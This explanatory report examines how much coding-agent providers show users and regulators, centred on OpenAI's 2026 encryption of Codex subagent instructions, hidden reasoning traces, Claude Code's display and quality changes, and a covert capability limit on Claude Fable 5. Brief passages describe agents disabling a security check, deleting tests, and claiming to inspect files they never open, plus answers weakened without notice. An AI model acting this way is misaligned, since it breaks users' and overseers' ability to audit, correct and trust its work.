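# What AI companies let users and regulators see of their coding agents, and who answers when the inner workings are hidden

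## What happens inside a coding agent, and which parts can its user see?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits source code, runs commands on a computer and decides its next step with little supervision. It can fix bugs, write tests or build whole features from a request in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Each combines a large language model, which normally runs on a company's servers, with a smaller program on the user's machine that carries out the commands the model generates. The provider is the company that builds and runs the model or the tool, and the user is the person or team that works with the agent, usually a software developer.

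A single session can produce thousands of lines of text, but the user can read only some of them. Some text is encrypted when it reaches the user's machine, and some is never sent there. What the user can read also changes over time. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI began encrypting the instructions that Codex agents send one another. These limits matter most after something has gone wrong, when somebody has to find out what the agent did, on whose instruction, and who should answer for it.

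### One session, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by a member of OpenAI's technical staff, describes how Codex works. The program on the user's machine assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns a message instead of another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

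In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model also receives a system message, a list of available tools and instructions written for that model. Codex then adds a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user has saved in configuration files, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last.

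The provider's system prompt, used loosely here to mean everything the company tells the model beforehand, is partly public. OpenAI publishes the model-specific instructions in Codex's open-source repository, and users can replace them with their own file. But OpenAI's server supplies the content of the system message, which is not in the request sent from the user's machine. For Claude Code, Anthropic states that the transcript on the user's disk can include the system prompt and the tool definitions.

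The next part is the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Codex receives it as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, which Codex sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Only OpenAI's server can decrypt the block. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, as of June 2026 a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (tokens are the small units of text that a model processes) on one problem, and OpenAI bills them as output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only about 14 per cent of them. The customer receives a summary of the reasoning only if their program requests one.

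The user can read all of the tool call that follows. In Bolin's example, the model asks to use the shell, the program that runs typed commands, to print the README file. Codex runs the command on the user's machine and adds the file's contents to the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, network access is off by default, a sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so outside services that the user connects must enforce their own restrictions. The calls and their results are the best evidence in the session of what an agent did, since they record the commands that ran and their output.

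For larger jobs, a parent agent divides up the task and starts a subagent for each part. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* page said that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, that the user could inspect any agent's thread, and that each permission request was labeled with the thread it came from. OpenAI has since added a multi-agent mode to its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes the mode as a test version for the GPT-5.6 models. In this mode, the parent can start subagents without being asked, and those can start more, with no fixed limit on depth. The customer's program receives a record of each start, with the names of the agents and the direction of every message, but the text of the assignment is encrypted and reasoning summaries are unavailable. OpenAI also gives every agent standing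 instructions that the customer can read in the guide but cannot edit or remove.

Claude Code shows little of its subagents' work on screen but saves more of it to disk. According to Anthropic, each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary to the main conversation, where the delegation appears as a single row with a name and a short description. Anthropic also says that the parent agent starts a subagent through an ordinary tool call, and that messages from inside the subagent carry an identifier for that call. In a developer's blog post, *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, Pearce says that each subagent has its own trace file. A second post, *Inside the subagent trace file*, describes a small companion file that identifies the tool call that started each subagent. A user willing to read these files can therefore trace the chain from her request to the subagent.

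Long sessions can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with something shorter. According to Bolin, the user originally typed a command, the model wrote a plain-text summary, and the conversation continued from that summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length, and OpenAI's server returns a result that includes an encrypted item preserving, in Bolin's words, "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The earlier messages may well remain in the user's log, but the user cannot check which of them the model can still use, or whether it has kept an early instruction such as "do not touch the billing code". In Claude Code, a compacted stretch seems to begin with a readable message, according to an unsigned technical note,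 *Claude Code Transcript Format*.

The session ends with the final answer, which in Bolin's example is a sentence reporting that the diagram is in place. Users are most likely to read this part, but it is only the model's description of the changes it made to the file.

| Item | Origin | Storage | Normal readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user | Session log on the user's machine; a copy goes to the provider with each query | User and provider |
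| Provider's system prompt | Codex: partly the public repository, partly OpenAI's server | Same places; in Claude Code, sometimes the local transcript too | Public part: anyone. Server's part: provider |
| Reasoning trace | Model, on the provider's server | Codex: encrypted block that passes through the user's machine | Provider. The user gets a summary at most |
| Tool call | Model, on the provider's server | Session log | User and provider |
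| Tool result | Usually the user's machine | Session log; a copy goes to the provider | User and provider |
| Start of a subagent | Parent agent | OpenAI's multi-agent mode: wherever the customer's program saves it. Claude Code: transcript and trace files | OpenAI: user reads the names, provider reads the text. Claude Code: user and provider |
| Compressed history | Codex: OpenAI's server | Codex: encrypted item. Claude Code: apparently a message in the transcript | Codex: provider. Claude Code: apparently the user too |
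| Final answer | Model, on the provider's server | Session log | User and provider |

To see what an agent did, users depend largely on the session log, the record of the session on their own machine. *Codex CLI Session History* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex writes one file per session, sorted by date, with the prompts, responses, tool calls and tool outputs. Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted, so a password printed by a command ends up in them, and Anthropic lets users turn them off. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, which can remove most of a user's record. *Claude Code Adapter*, from the monitoring tool Apache SkyWalking, reports that 330 of the 345 sessions in one prompt history had no surviving transcript. Copilot CLI copies session data to the user's GitHub account by default, though for business customers an administrator's policy decides. If a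 bug surfaces three months after the agent wrote it, the user's side may have no log left to read, even if the provider encrypted nothing.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Encryption is only one reason a process can be hard to see into. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the models.

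Codex's encrypted reasoning block contains text that OpenAI can decrypt but the user cannot. OpenAI withholds this text as a matter of policy, which it could change. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company exposes reasoning tokens only in summarised form "for safety". However, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, give the raw trace to whoever runs them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing that trace to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal rules that the operator meant to keep private.

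Even when nothing is hidden, a user may lack the expertise to understand what an agent did. Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to repair her online checkout. The log on her laptop is complete, and one line shows the agent turning off the check that verifies the payment server's identity, but she doesn't realize that this puts her customers' card details at risk. More disclosure wouldn't teach her to read code, but the provider could give clearer warnings, or she could hire someone to read the log.

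Suppose the model behind an agent has to choose between two software libraries that would both do the job, and it picks the one with a security flaw. An expert with the full log, the decrypted reasoning and all of the model's billions of numerical parameters could still fail to establish why. The parameters do not translate into reasons a person can follow, and a reasoning trace may not reflect what caused the choice.

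Secrecy is the only one of these barriers that a company can remove simply by choosing to. That makes it the natural target for users' complaints and regulation, but also limits what either can achieve. Secrecy can also overlap with the other barriers. OpenAI encrypts Codex's compacted history, but Bolin's phrase about "latent understanding" leaves open whether the decrypted history would be ordinary prose.

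### Who has to answer, and to whom

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives "accountability" a narrower meaning than openness, for which it is often used as a synonym. In his definition, developed for European public bodies, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. The possibility of consequences is enough for Bovens, so a forum may accept a good explanation and take no further action.

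He says explicitly that transparency falls short of this, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Bolin's article, for example, tells the public a lot about Codex, but OpenAI chose the subject and the level of detail, and no reader can make the company answer a follow-up question.

Several parties can stand on one side or the other of such a relationship when a coding agent is involved:

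- The provider builds and runs the model or tool. It decides what to encrypt, and it holds the keys.
- The user gives the agent its task and normally has the session log.
- The deployer, a term from EU law, is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. This is often the user's employer, and a freelancer may be user and deployer at once.
- A regulator is a public authority that enforces rules on the others. It has no log of its own and depends on what it can demand.
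- An outside auditor examines a provider or deployer independently, within whatever access the contract or the law grants.
- People affected by the software may never have heard of the agent. They see only what the finished program does to them.

Suppose an agent at a software supplier deletes a clinic's appointment records, and patients miss their treatment. The supplier has to explain the deletion to the clinic and perhaps to a regulator. Unless it can reconstruct which agent deleted the records and what that agent was working from, it can only guess or repeat the agent's final message. To question that explanation, the regulator needs evidence besides the supplier's word.

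Judging an act requires finer detail. A developer may have asked for the deletion, a parent agent may have added it when writing the subagent's assignment, or the subagent may have gone beyond a harmless instruction. The log contains the same command in all three cases, but each calls for a different verdict. A fine or a claim for damages must be directed at a particular party, so the record must connect the act to that party. Records are needed for every part of accountability, which "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" (Olsen, 2015).

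Some OpenAI customers have an arrangement called zero data retention. Bolin explains that OpenAI then keeps the customer's decryption key but not the customer's data. If the supplier in the example had such a contract and had saved the encrypted blocks, it would need OpenAI to decrypt them, and OpenAI would have no copy of its own. The patients would have to persuade both companies to help reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

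## What did OpenAI change when Codex began to encrypt instructions between agents?

Until June 2026, Codex saved the instructions that a parent agent gave its subagents as ordinary text in the session log. If a subagent edited the wrong file, the user could open the log and read what the parent had asked it to do. OpenAI then changed Codex so that the log contains only an encrypted version, which OpenAI can decrypt but the user cannot. The change first affected users of a newer, experimental way of running several agents at once. By mid-July it also affected anyone who ran subagents on either of the two larger GPT-5.6 models.

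### From an experimental feature to a compulsory one

Codex has two systems for passing work between agents, MultiAgentV1 and MultiAgentV2. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" into Codex's public code repository. The change applies when an agent starts a subagent, sends a message to an existing agent, or gives an existing agent more work. OpenAI left MultiAgentV1 untouched, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), a blog post that traces the change through the code. Daniel Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) reports that the encryption reached users three days after the merge, in version 0.138.0 of the Codex command-line tool.

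On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of a payment service called Zolvat, filed a bug report on GitHub, where OpenAI hosts Codex's code. He called the encryption a regression, meaning an update that breaks something that used to work. In his view, it had broken the audit trail, the records that let someone else reconstruct which agent had told which other agent to do what.

At that point users could in principle avoid the encryption by staying on the older system, but people running GPT-5.5 could not. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that for a while the switch to turn encryption off had no effect with that model, and a separate bug report on GitHub describes the same problem. OpenAI has apparently since moved GPT-5.5 back to sending readable instructions.

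On 14 July, OpenAI released Codex version 0.144.4, which Daniel Vaughan says made MultiAgentV2 the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The Decoder describes the encryption of instructions between agents as forced for these two models, while Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, still sent instructions unencrypted. In July, two colleagues running the same job on the same version of Codex could therefore get different records if one picked Terra and the other Luna.

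The exact dates and version numbers come from personal blogs that cite the repository. The Decoder's report supports the outline that encryption began in early June and later became mandatory for Sol and Terra.

OpenAI also removed the short previews of encrypted tasks from the Codex program. *Codex Is Still Open Source* treats this as proof that the company removed the readable text on purpose. That seems a bit strong, since a preview of encrypted text would show only gibberish and removing it could have been tidying. The title of the June change is better evidence that OpenAI meant to encrypt the messages.

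### One instruction, before and after

Suppose a developer asks Codex to check a new version of an app before release. The parent agent decides to hand the login code to a subagent, with the instruction "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." (The sentence is the blog's own sample log entry.)

Before the change, the model on OpenAI's server generated this sentence as part of a request to start a subagent. The Codex program on the developer's machine received the sentence in plain text, saved it in the log and passed it to the subagent. The subagent's model also runs on OpenAI's servers, so the sentence then went back to OpenAI.

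The route is the same under MultiAgentV2, but the developer's machine never receives the sentence in readable form:

1. The parent's model generates the sentence on OpenAI's server.
2. OpenAI's API replaces the sentence with ciphertext, a string that is meaningless without the key, before the request leaves the server.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext on the developer's machine. The log entry has one field for readable content, which stays empty, and another for encrypted content, which holds the string.
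4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same string back to OpenAI unchanged.
5. OpenAI's server decrypts the string and gives the subagent the original sentence.

The subagent's task is the same as before. The Codex program's code is public, so the developer can study or rewrite it, but this doesn't help her read the sentence because the program has no key and decryption happens on a server she doesn't control.

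OpenAI runs the models behind both agents, encrypts and decrypts the message between them, and holds the key. The developer, who set the task and on whose machine the subagent's commands will run, cannot read the message. This differs from the end-to-end encryption in some messaging apps, where only the people in the conversation can read the messages and the company that carries them cannot.

The encryption hides the instruction from someone who steals the log or another program that reads it. But the same log contains the developer's prompts and the output of every command in plain text, so a thief would still learn most of what happened in the session.

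OpenAI was already encrypting the model's reasoning and the compacted history in the same way. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that the June change was different in kind, because an instruction sets another agent to work, whereas reasoning stays within one model. An instruction is also closer to what Codex had always left readable, such as prompts and commands.

### What stays readable

The encryption covers the messages between agents and leaves the rest of a subagent's work visible. In Codex, the user can still read:

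- her own request to the parent agent
- when each subagent started
- which tools it used and which commands it ran
- the output of those commands
- the changes it made to the code
- the result it returned at the end.

Users can often infer the instruction from what the subagent did and reported. If it opened the login code, ran its tests and reported two failures, the parent probably asked it to check the login code. The inference is least reliable when the subagent did something strange, such as deleting the tests, because it could have been following a bad instruction or misreading a good one.

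Records from the API's multi-agent mode reveal a little more. In a sample record from OpenAI's guide to this mode, a parent starts a subagent with an encrypted instruction, but the task name, "agent_a", is readable. So is the setting that controls how much of the parent's conversation the subagent receives, which is "all" in the sample. The subagent had apparently seen the whole conversation, including the user's request, but a reader of the record couldn't tell what the parent then told it to do. A more descriptive task name, such as "reviewer", would hint at the subagent's role.

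In this mode, messages from a subagent back to its parent are also encrypted, as the guide's sample shows. However, OpenAI's sample programs print the text that each subagent generates, labelled with the agent's name. So a customer can apparently save a subagent's written answer, even though the message carrying it to the parent is unreadable.

### Remizov's proposal

Remizov proposed that Codex keep sending the encrypted message to the subagent but also save a readable copy of the task. Daniel Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) describes the copy as a separate field that Codex would write to the session history and to the technical traces that companies collect for monitoring. Codex would do this for new subagents, messages and follow-up tasks, so that any later corrections would be as readable in the log as the first assignment.

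He also built a working version in a fork, an altered copy of Codex. According to Daniel Vaughan, the fork has a setting with three options: encrypted messages only, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or plain text throughout. The fork shows the task in the parent's terminal window and marks each message in the subagent's history with its sender. It also keeps the messages between agents when a user closes and resumes a session. Each readable copy can be at most 8 KiB, or about 8,000 characters of English, which should be enough for most assignments but might not fit one that includes a long file.

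Codex has no key, so it could not produce the readable copy in Remizov's design from the ciphertext. Either OpenAI's server would have to send the instruction in both forms, or the model would have to write it a second time in a field that stays readable. If the model wrote it twice, the two versions could differ, and nothing on the user's machine could detect the difference. Before June, this problem did not exist because the log recorded the same instruction that Codex passed on. The copy would make the log useful again for everyday debugging, but an auditor would have to trust OpenAI or its model to provide an accurate one.

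Vaughan counted more than 20 thumbs-up reactions to the bug report on 17 July and 27 interactions ten days later. These small counts come from people who went looking for the issue, so they are weak evidence of how many Codex users mind the change. In the French trade press, *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions* quotes Remizov joking that nobody wants to build Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, and then be unable to audit it. Another developer called the lack of transparency catastrophic.

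### Failed handoffs and workarounds

According to several developers cited by The Decoder, handoffs to subagents sometimes failed because the encrypted content could not be decrypted. Some of these failures occurred even when the parent and the subagent used the same model, so a mismatch between models cannot be the whole explanation. These users' reports don't establish how common the failures were or what caused them.

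A plain-text instruction cannot fail this way because it doesn't need to be decrypted. Encryption also makes the failure harder to repair, because a user who can't read the lost instruction can't paste it into a new request and has to ask the parent agent to write it again.

Users could avoid the encryption in several ways, none of them very good. They could switch to Luna and give up the larger models. They could install Remizov's fork, but OpenAI does not maintain it, so they would have to add later security fixes themselves. According to the French report, some developers stopped using subagents and others turned to third-party open-source tools.

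Daniel Vaughan suggests turning MultiAgentV2 off in Codex's settings, so that a single agent does all the work and its log is readable. He warns that users had already reported GPT-5.5 ignoring this setting. It may not work for Sol and Terra either, because The Decoder describes the encryption as forced. Vaughan also advises users to make Codex ask for approval before it starts a subagent, because he says the approval request contains the instruction before encryption. That seems inconsistent with how the encryption works, since the instruction is already encrypted when it reaches the user's machine. A team would need to test this approach before relying on it.

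### What OpenAI had said about logs in May

Four weeks before the code change, OpenAI (2026) described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* how it supervises Codex on its own staff's computers. It said that "security teams need visibility into what these agents are doing and why". Traditional security logs can record that a program started, a file changed or something tried to connect to the network, but the security team still has to work out why Codex did it and what the user wanted.

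OpenAI presented Codex's own logs as the way to see what the agent did. Codex can export users' prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, the results of tool calls, the use of connected outside services, and the network connections it allowed or blocked. At OpenAI, an alert about unusual behaviour goes to a second AI agent, which reads these logs, starting from the user's original request. It then gives its analysis to the security team, which has to decide whether the behaviour was normal, a harmless mistake or a real threat.

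The post does not promise that customers can read the instructions between agents. Its list of exported events omits them, though the list only gives examples. So the June change did not break an explicit commitment, but it made OpenAI's stated goal harder to reach for anyone who uses subagents, because the user's request is no longer the instruction that the acting agent received.

An example in OpenAI's Codex documentation from May shows how much a user's prompt can differ from the assignment a subagent receives. In the sample prompt, the user asks for a review of some code changes, with a separate agent for each of six points. The first point is "Security issue". The parent agent has to turn those two words into an assignment, deciding which files matter, what counts as a problem and perhaps whether the subagent should fix anything it finds. If that subagent later sets off an alert, the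 security team will find the user's two words in the exported prompt, but not the assignment, which would be the most direct evidence of what the subagent was trying to do.

OpenAI said in its May post that business and education customers can also get Codex activity logs through its Compliance Platform, a service for supervising how their staff use OpenAI's products. OpenAI holds the key, so it could in principle put decrypted instructions there. Its description of these logs in the post doesn't mention instructions between agents, so it is unclear whether a company that pays for the service can read more than an individual developer can.

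### Suggested reasons for the change

OpenAI gave no reason in the code change and had still given none when The Decoder reported the story. Every explanation so far is a guess, including those that commentators present with some confidence.

The most common guess is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Instructions between agents show how a strong model divides up a difficult job, so they could be useful training material for a weaker one. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A related guess is that the instructions reveal OpenAI's methods for coordinating agents, which it may regard as trade secrets.

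The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason. The customer's program holds encrypted blocks, such as the reasoning, between requests, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep a readable copy on its own servers. But this explains the June change only in part, because under the older system the user's machine already stored the instruction and sent it back in plain text. OpenAI could have continued to keep the text off its servers without making it unreadable to the user.

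*Codex Is Still Open Source* also mentions two technical possibilities. OpenAI may have wanted to prevent anyone from altering an instruction as it passes through the user's machine, or to make Codex consistent with its cloud service for running several agents. The second possibility fits with the API's multi-agent mode, which also encrypts its messages, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI designed the API that way.

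Whether Remizov's proposal would suit OpenAI depends on the company's actual reason for encrypting the messages. If OpenAI wants to protect them from tampering, it can add a readable copy to the log and lose nothing. If it wants to keep the text away from competitors, a readable copy would defeat the purpose, because a competitor can open a Codex account and collect the logs.

### The position in late 2026

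On 21 July, OpenAI released version 0.145.0 of Codex, whose 356 changes included work to stabilise MultiAgentV2, but the bug report stayed open. Accounts of OpenAI's response to the report differ slightly. On 25 July, Daniel Vaughan wrote that an OpenAI contributor had declined the requested changes and said the protocol was still under development. Two days later, Daniel Vaughan (2026) described the report as open and without an official response. Both can be true if the contributor's comment was not a formal statement from the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI has replied since then or whether a later version of Codex has restored the readable text.

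OpenAI's API documentation is more recent and shows no move back towards readable instructions. In July, OpenAI's guide to the multi-agent mode covered only the GPT-5.6 models. By November, the guide also covered GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and still described the messages between agents as encrypted. The mode was still a test version, and OpenAI warned that the format of its records might change.

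| Model | Instructions in Codex, July 2026 | Instructions in the API's multi-agent mode, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apparently readable again | Model not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Not yet available | Encrypted |

Luna's two entries differ because what the customer can read depends on both the model and the system that carries the message. For the same reason, we can't tell from the API guide what Codex did with the newer models in November. OpenAI had apparently moved GPT-5.5 from one path to the other within a few weeks, so it could have made a different choice for Codex.

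OpenAI also offers an Agents API, in which it supplies the program that coordinates the agents. In October, OpenAI's guide to the API was less definite about what customers can read. It said that records of one agent starting or messaging another "can omit message content", and that text between agents appears "when available". It didn't explain what determines whether the text is available. Customers can look through each subagent's saved history and trace any command to the agent that ran it. They can therefore find out which agent deleted a file, but they may not be able to read the instruction that led to the deletion.

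## What else do providers change or withhold, and can users detect it?

The encrypted instructions in Codex are one of several cases in which a provider has changed what users of a coding agent can see, or how well the agent works. Users can notice text missing from the screen more easily than they can notice worse answers, because a model's answers already vary from one run to the next.

A user's chance of detecting a change depends largely on where the provider makes it. A determined user can usually find a change in the program on her own machine, but when the change is on the provider's server, she may have only the quality of the answers to judge by.

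### Hidden reasoning, from o1 to empty blocks

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for example to detect signs that the model was manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model is free to write anything in the trace, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its content rules or to please readers. But it also did not want to show users a trace without that training. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

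The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the trace. It is a weaker reason to hide the trace, because it then depends on OpenAI giving in to pressure to clean up a trace the public could read. OpenAI's later gpt-oss models do show the raw trace, so the company evidently doesn't think the trace must always be hidden. Competitive advantage explains the secrecy more directly, because hiding the trace makes distillation harder. Hiding it also means that only OpenAI can check it for signs of manipulation, although the user is the one at risk. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

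Anthropic adopted summaries for its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, said this was to prevent misuse. The first few lines were more detailed, to help people improve their prompts, and Anthropic warned that the way it summarised might change. Like OpenAI, Anthropic charged customers for the full reasoning, not just the summary.

Anthropic now tells programmers that the reasoning text they receive is never the raw trace. A setting controls whether they get a summary or an empty block, and many models default to the empty block. The price is the same either way, so a programmer who keeps the default settings may pay for reasoning and see none of it, as with OpenAI's API.

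Claude Code followed the same course within a few months. In January 2026, Anthropic added a live display of the model's thinking to the tool's transcript view. It then turned thinking summaries off by default in interactive sessions, according to its *Week 14 · March 30* (2026). Users can turn them back on with one setting, but they have to know it exists, and Anthropic announced it in one line of a list of smaller improvements.

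Some users had relied on this text to correct the agent. One developer on the forum Hacker News said the model often wrote that it needed to look at several things and then didn't. While he could read its thinking, he could interrupt the model and send it back to look at them.

### The file names in Claude Code

Before Anthropic released version 2.1.20 of Claude Code on 27 January 2026, the tool listed each file the agent read, with the number of lines. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) gives an example that lists package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md. The new version replaced such lists with a line like "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names.

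Anthropic's release notes were little help to anyone wondering why the names had disappeared. The most relevant line seems to be about the tense of the short status lines, which would be present while the agent was working ("Reading") and past afterwards ("Read").

A developer who writes as Yoshi objected in a blog post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", and a long argument followed on Hacker News. Several users said they watched the file names to catch mistakes early. A chief technology officer explained that in a large codebase the word "payment" can appear in unrelated parts of the business, so the agent easily starts in the wrong place. He couldn't tell from a count of files whether they were the right ones. He wanted to see in the first three seconds what the agent was reading, and then get on with something else.

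Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny. He said an early version of the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, while the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days. It therefore produced far more output, and users had complained of being overwhelmed by it. He said Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month and most users preferred it, though the company had "missed the mark" for some.

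The point about volume is fair. The claim about most users is harder to assess, because Cherny gave no figures and the month of testing took place inside Anthropic.

Cherny changed "verbose mode", which had shown nearly everything, so that it showed the file paths but left the model's thinking and other detail behind a shortcut. Many people in the thread kept rejecting verbose mode, apparently because they remembered the old version, and Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. He also promised to remove subagents' full output from the mode in the next release.

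A screen-reader user, replying to Boris Cherny in the same thread, wrote that sighted people can skip text they don't need, while he has to listen to every line. He found the short version useless and the long version far too detailed, so he asked for a simple option to show file paths and search patterns. Cherny answered that the new verbose mode should do this.

On 17 February, Anthropic changed Claude Code again for everyone, so that it shows the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent is reading or searching. The name disappears when the step ends. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation for an unofficial patch, explains that the program already has the names at that point but stops displaying them. The patch puts them back in brackets after the count. The documentation links to the original complaint on GitHub, which had 184 reactions at the time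 of writing. That is a modest number for a popular tool, but far more than the Codex encryption report had in July.

The file names remained in the session log. One developer used the log to build claude-devtools, which reconstructs the agent's reads, searches and edits as they happen and shows them in a separate window. Nobody could build an equivalent tool for Codex's instructions, because they are encrypted. Anthropic's change made it harder to interrupt an agent in time, but an investigator could still find out afterwards which files it had opened.

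### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. It did so because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A dialog box in the program explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the current setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic changed the default back to high on 7 April. The change had affected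 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Like Codex, Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request. On 26 March, to save time and money, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also noticed they were hitting their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug because the deletions stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed. The bug again affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

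On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, because the new Opus 4.7 model tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The change also affected Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

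The timing of the changes made them hard to tell apart. From 26 March to 7 April, a user could have the lower effort setting and the reasoning bug at the same time. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three was active. The length limit then arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so people trying the new model in Claude Code had no earlier experience of it without the limit to compare with.

Anthropic also struggled to identify the problems, despite having the source code and server records. It began investigating the reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then obscured it, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic says users made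 the fixes possible by sending feedback from inside the program or posting specific, reproducible examples.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports seven weeks of silent degradation before Anthropic explained the problem. "Silent" is too strong for the change to the effort setting, which Anthropic announced, but the company's account mentions no notice of the other two changes. LeadDev argues more convincingly that developers need information during an incident. An explanation in late April would have been little help to a team that had spent late March rewriting its prompts to fix the agent's forgetfulness.

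Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised broader tests for every system prompt change, slower rollouts, and more staff using the public version. It also said it never intentionally degrades its models.

### Answers weakened on purpose

Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to do just that for a small group of requests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety. If someone asked for help developing advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them or designing the chips they run on, Anthropic would limit how useful the answer was. The system card listed several possible methods, including altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that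 this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Fable 5 also had restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, but when those applied, users saw a notice and a less powerful model took over. The safeguard for AI development gave no notice and kept the same model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers began protesting within hours of the release. A day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

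Anthropic had defended the safeguard by saying that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguard avoided helping the people most willing to break those terms. Hiding it would presumably have made it more effective, because people who don't know they have triggered a safeguard have no reason to rephrase their requests. But a user caught by mistake wouldn't know either, and might spend weeks building a training system from a deliberately poor design. After a refusal, she could at least appeal or use another product. When Anthropic apologised, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the safeguards.

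Users learned about the safeguard because Anthropic described it in the system card. They probably would not have found it otherwise, at least for a long time.

Claude Code's release notes list a few cases in which users got a different model from the one they had chosen. In July 2025, Anthropic fixed a problem that gave some Max plan subscribers Sonnet when they had asked for Opus, the larger model. In January 2026, it fixed subagents that used the wrong model while compressing a conversation. A later note, from after Fable 5's release, describes a bug in which connecting through Remote Control, the feature for continuing a session from a browser or phone, was "silently switching the session's model". Anthropic disclosed these errors when it fixed them, but did not report in the notes how many people they affected or for how long.

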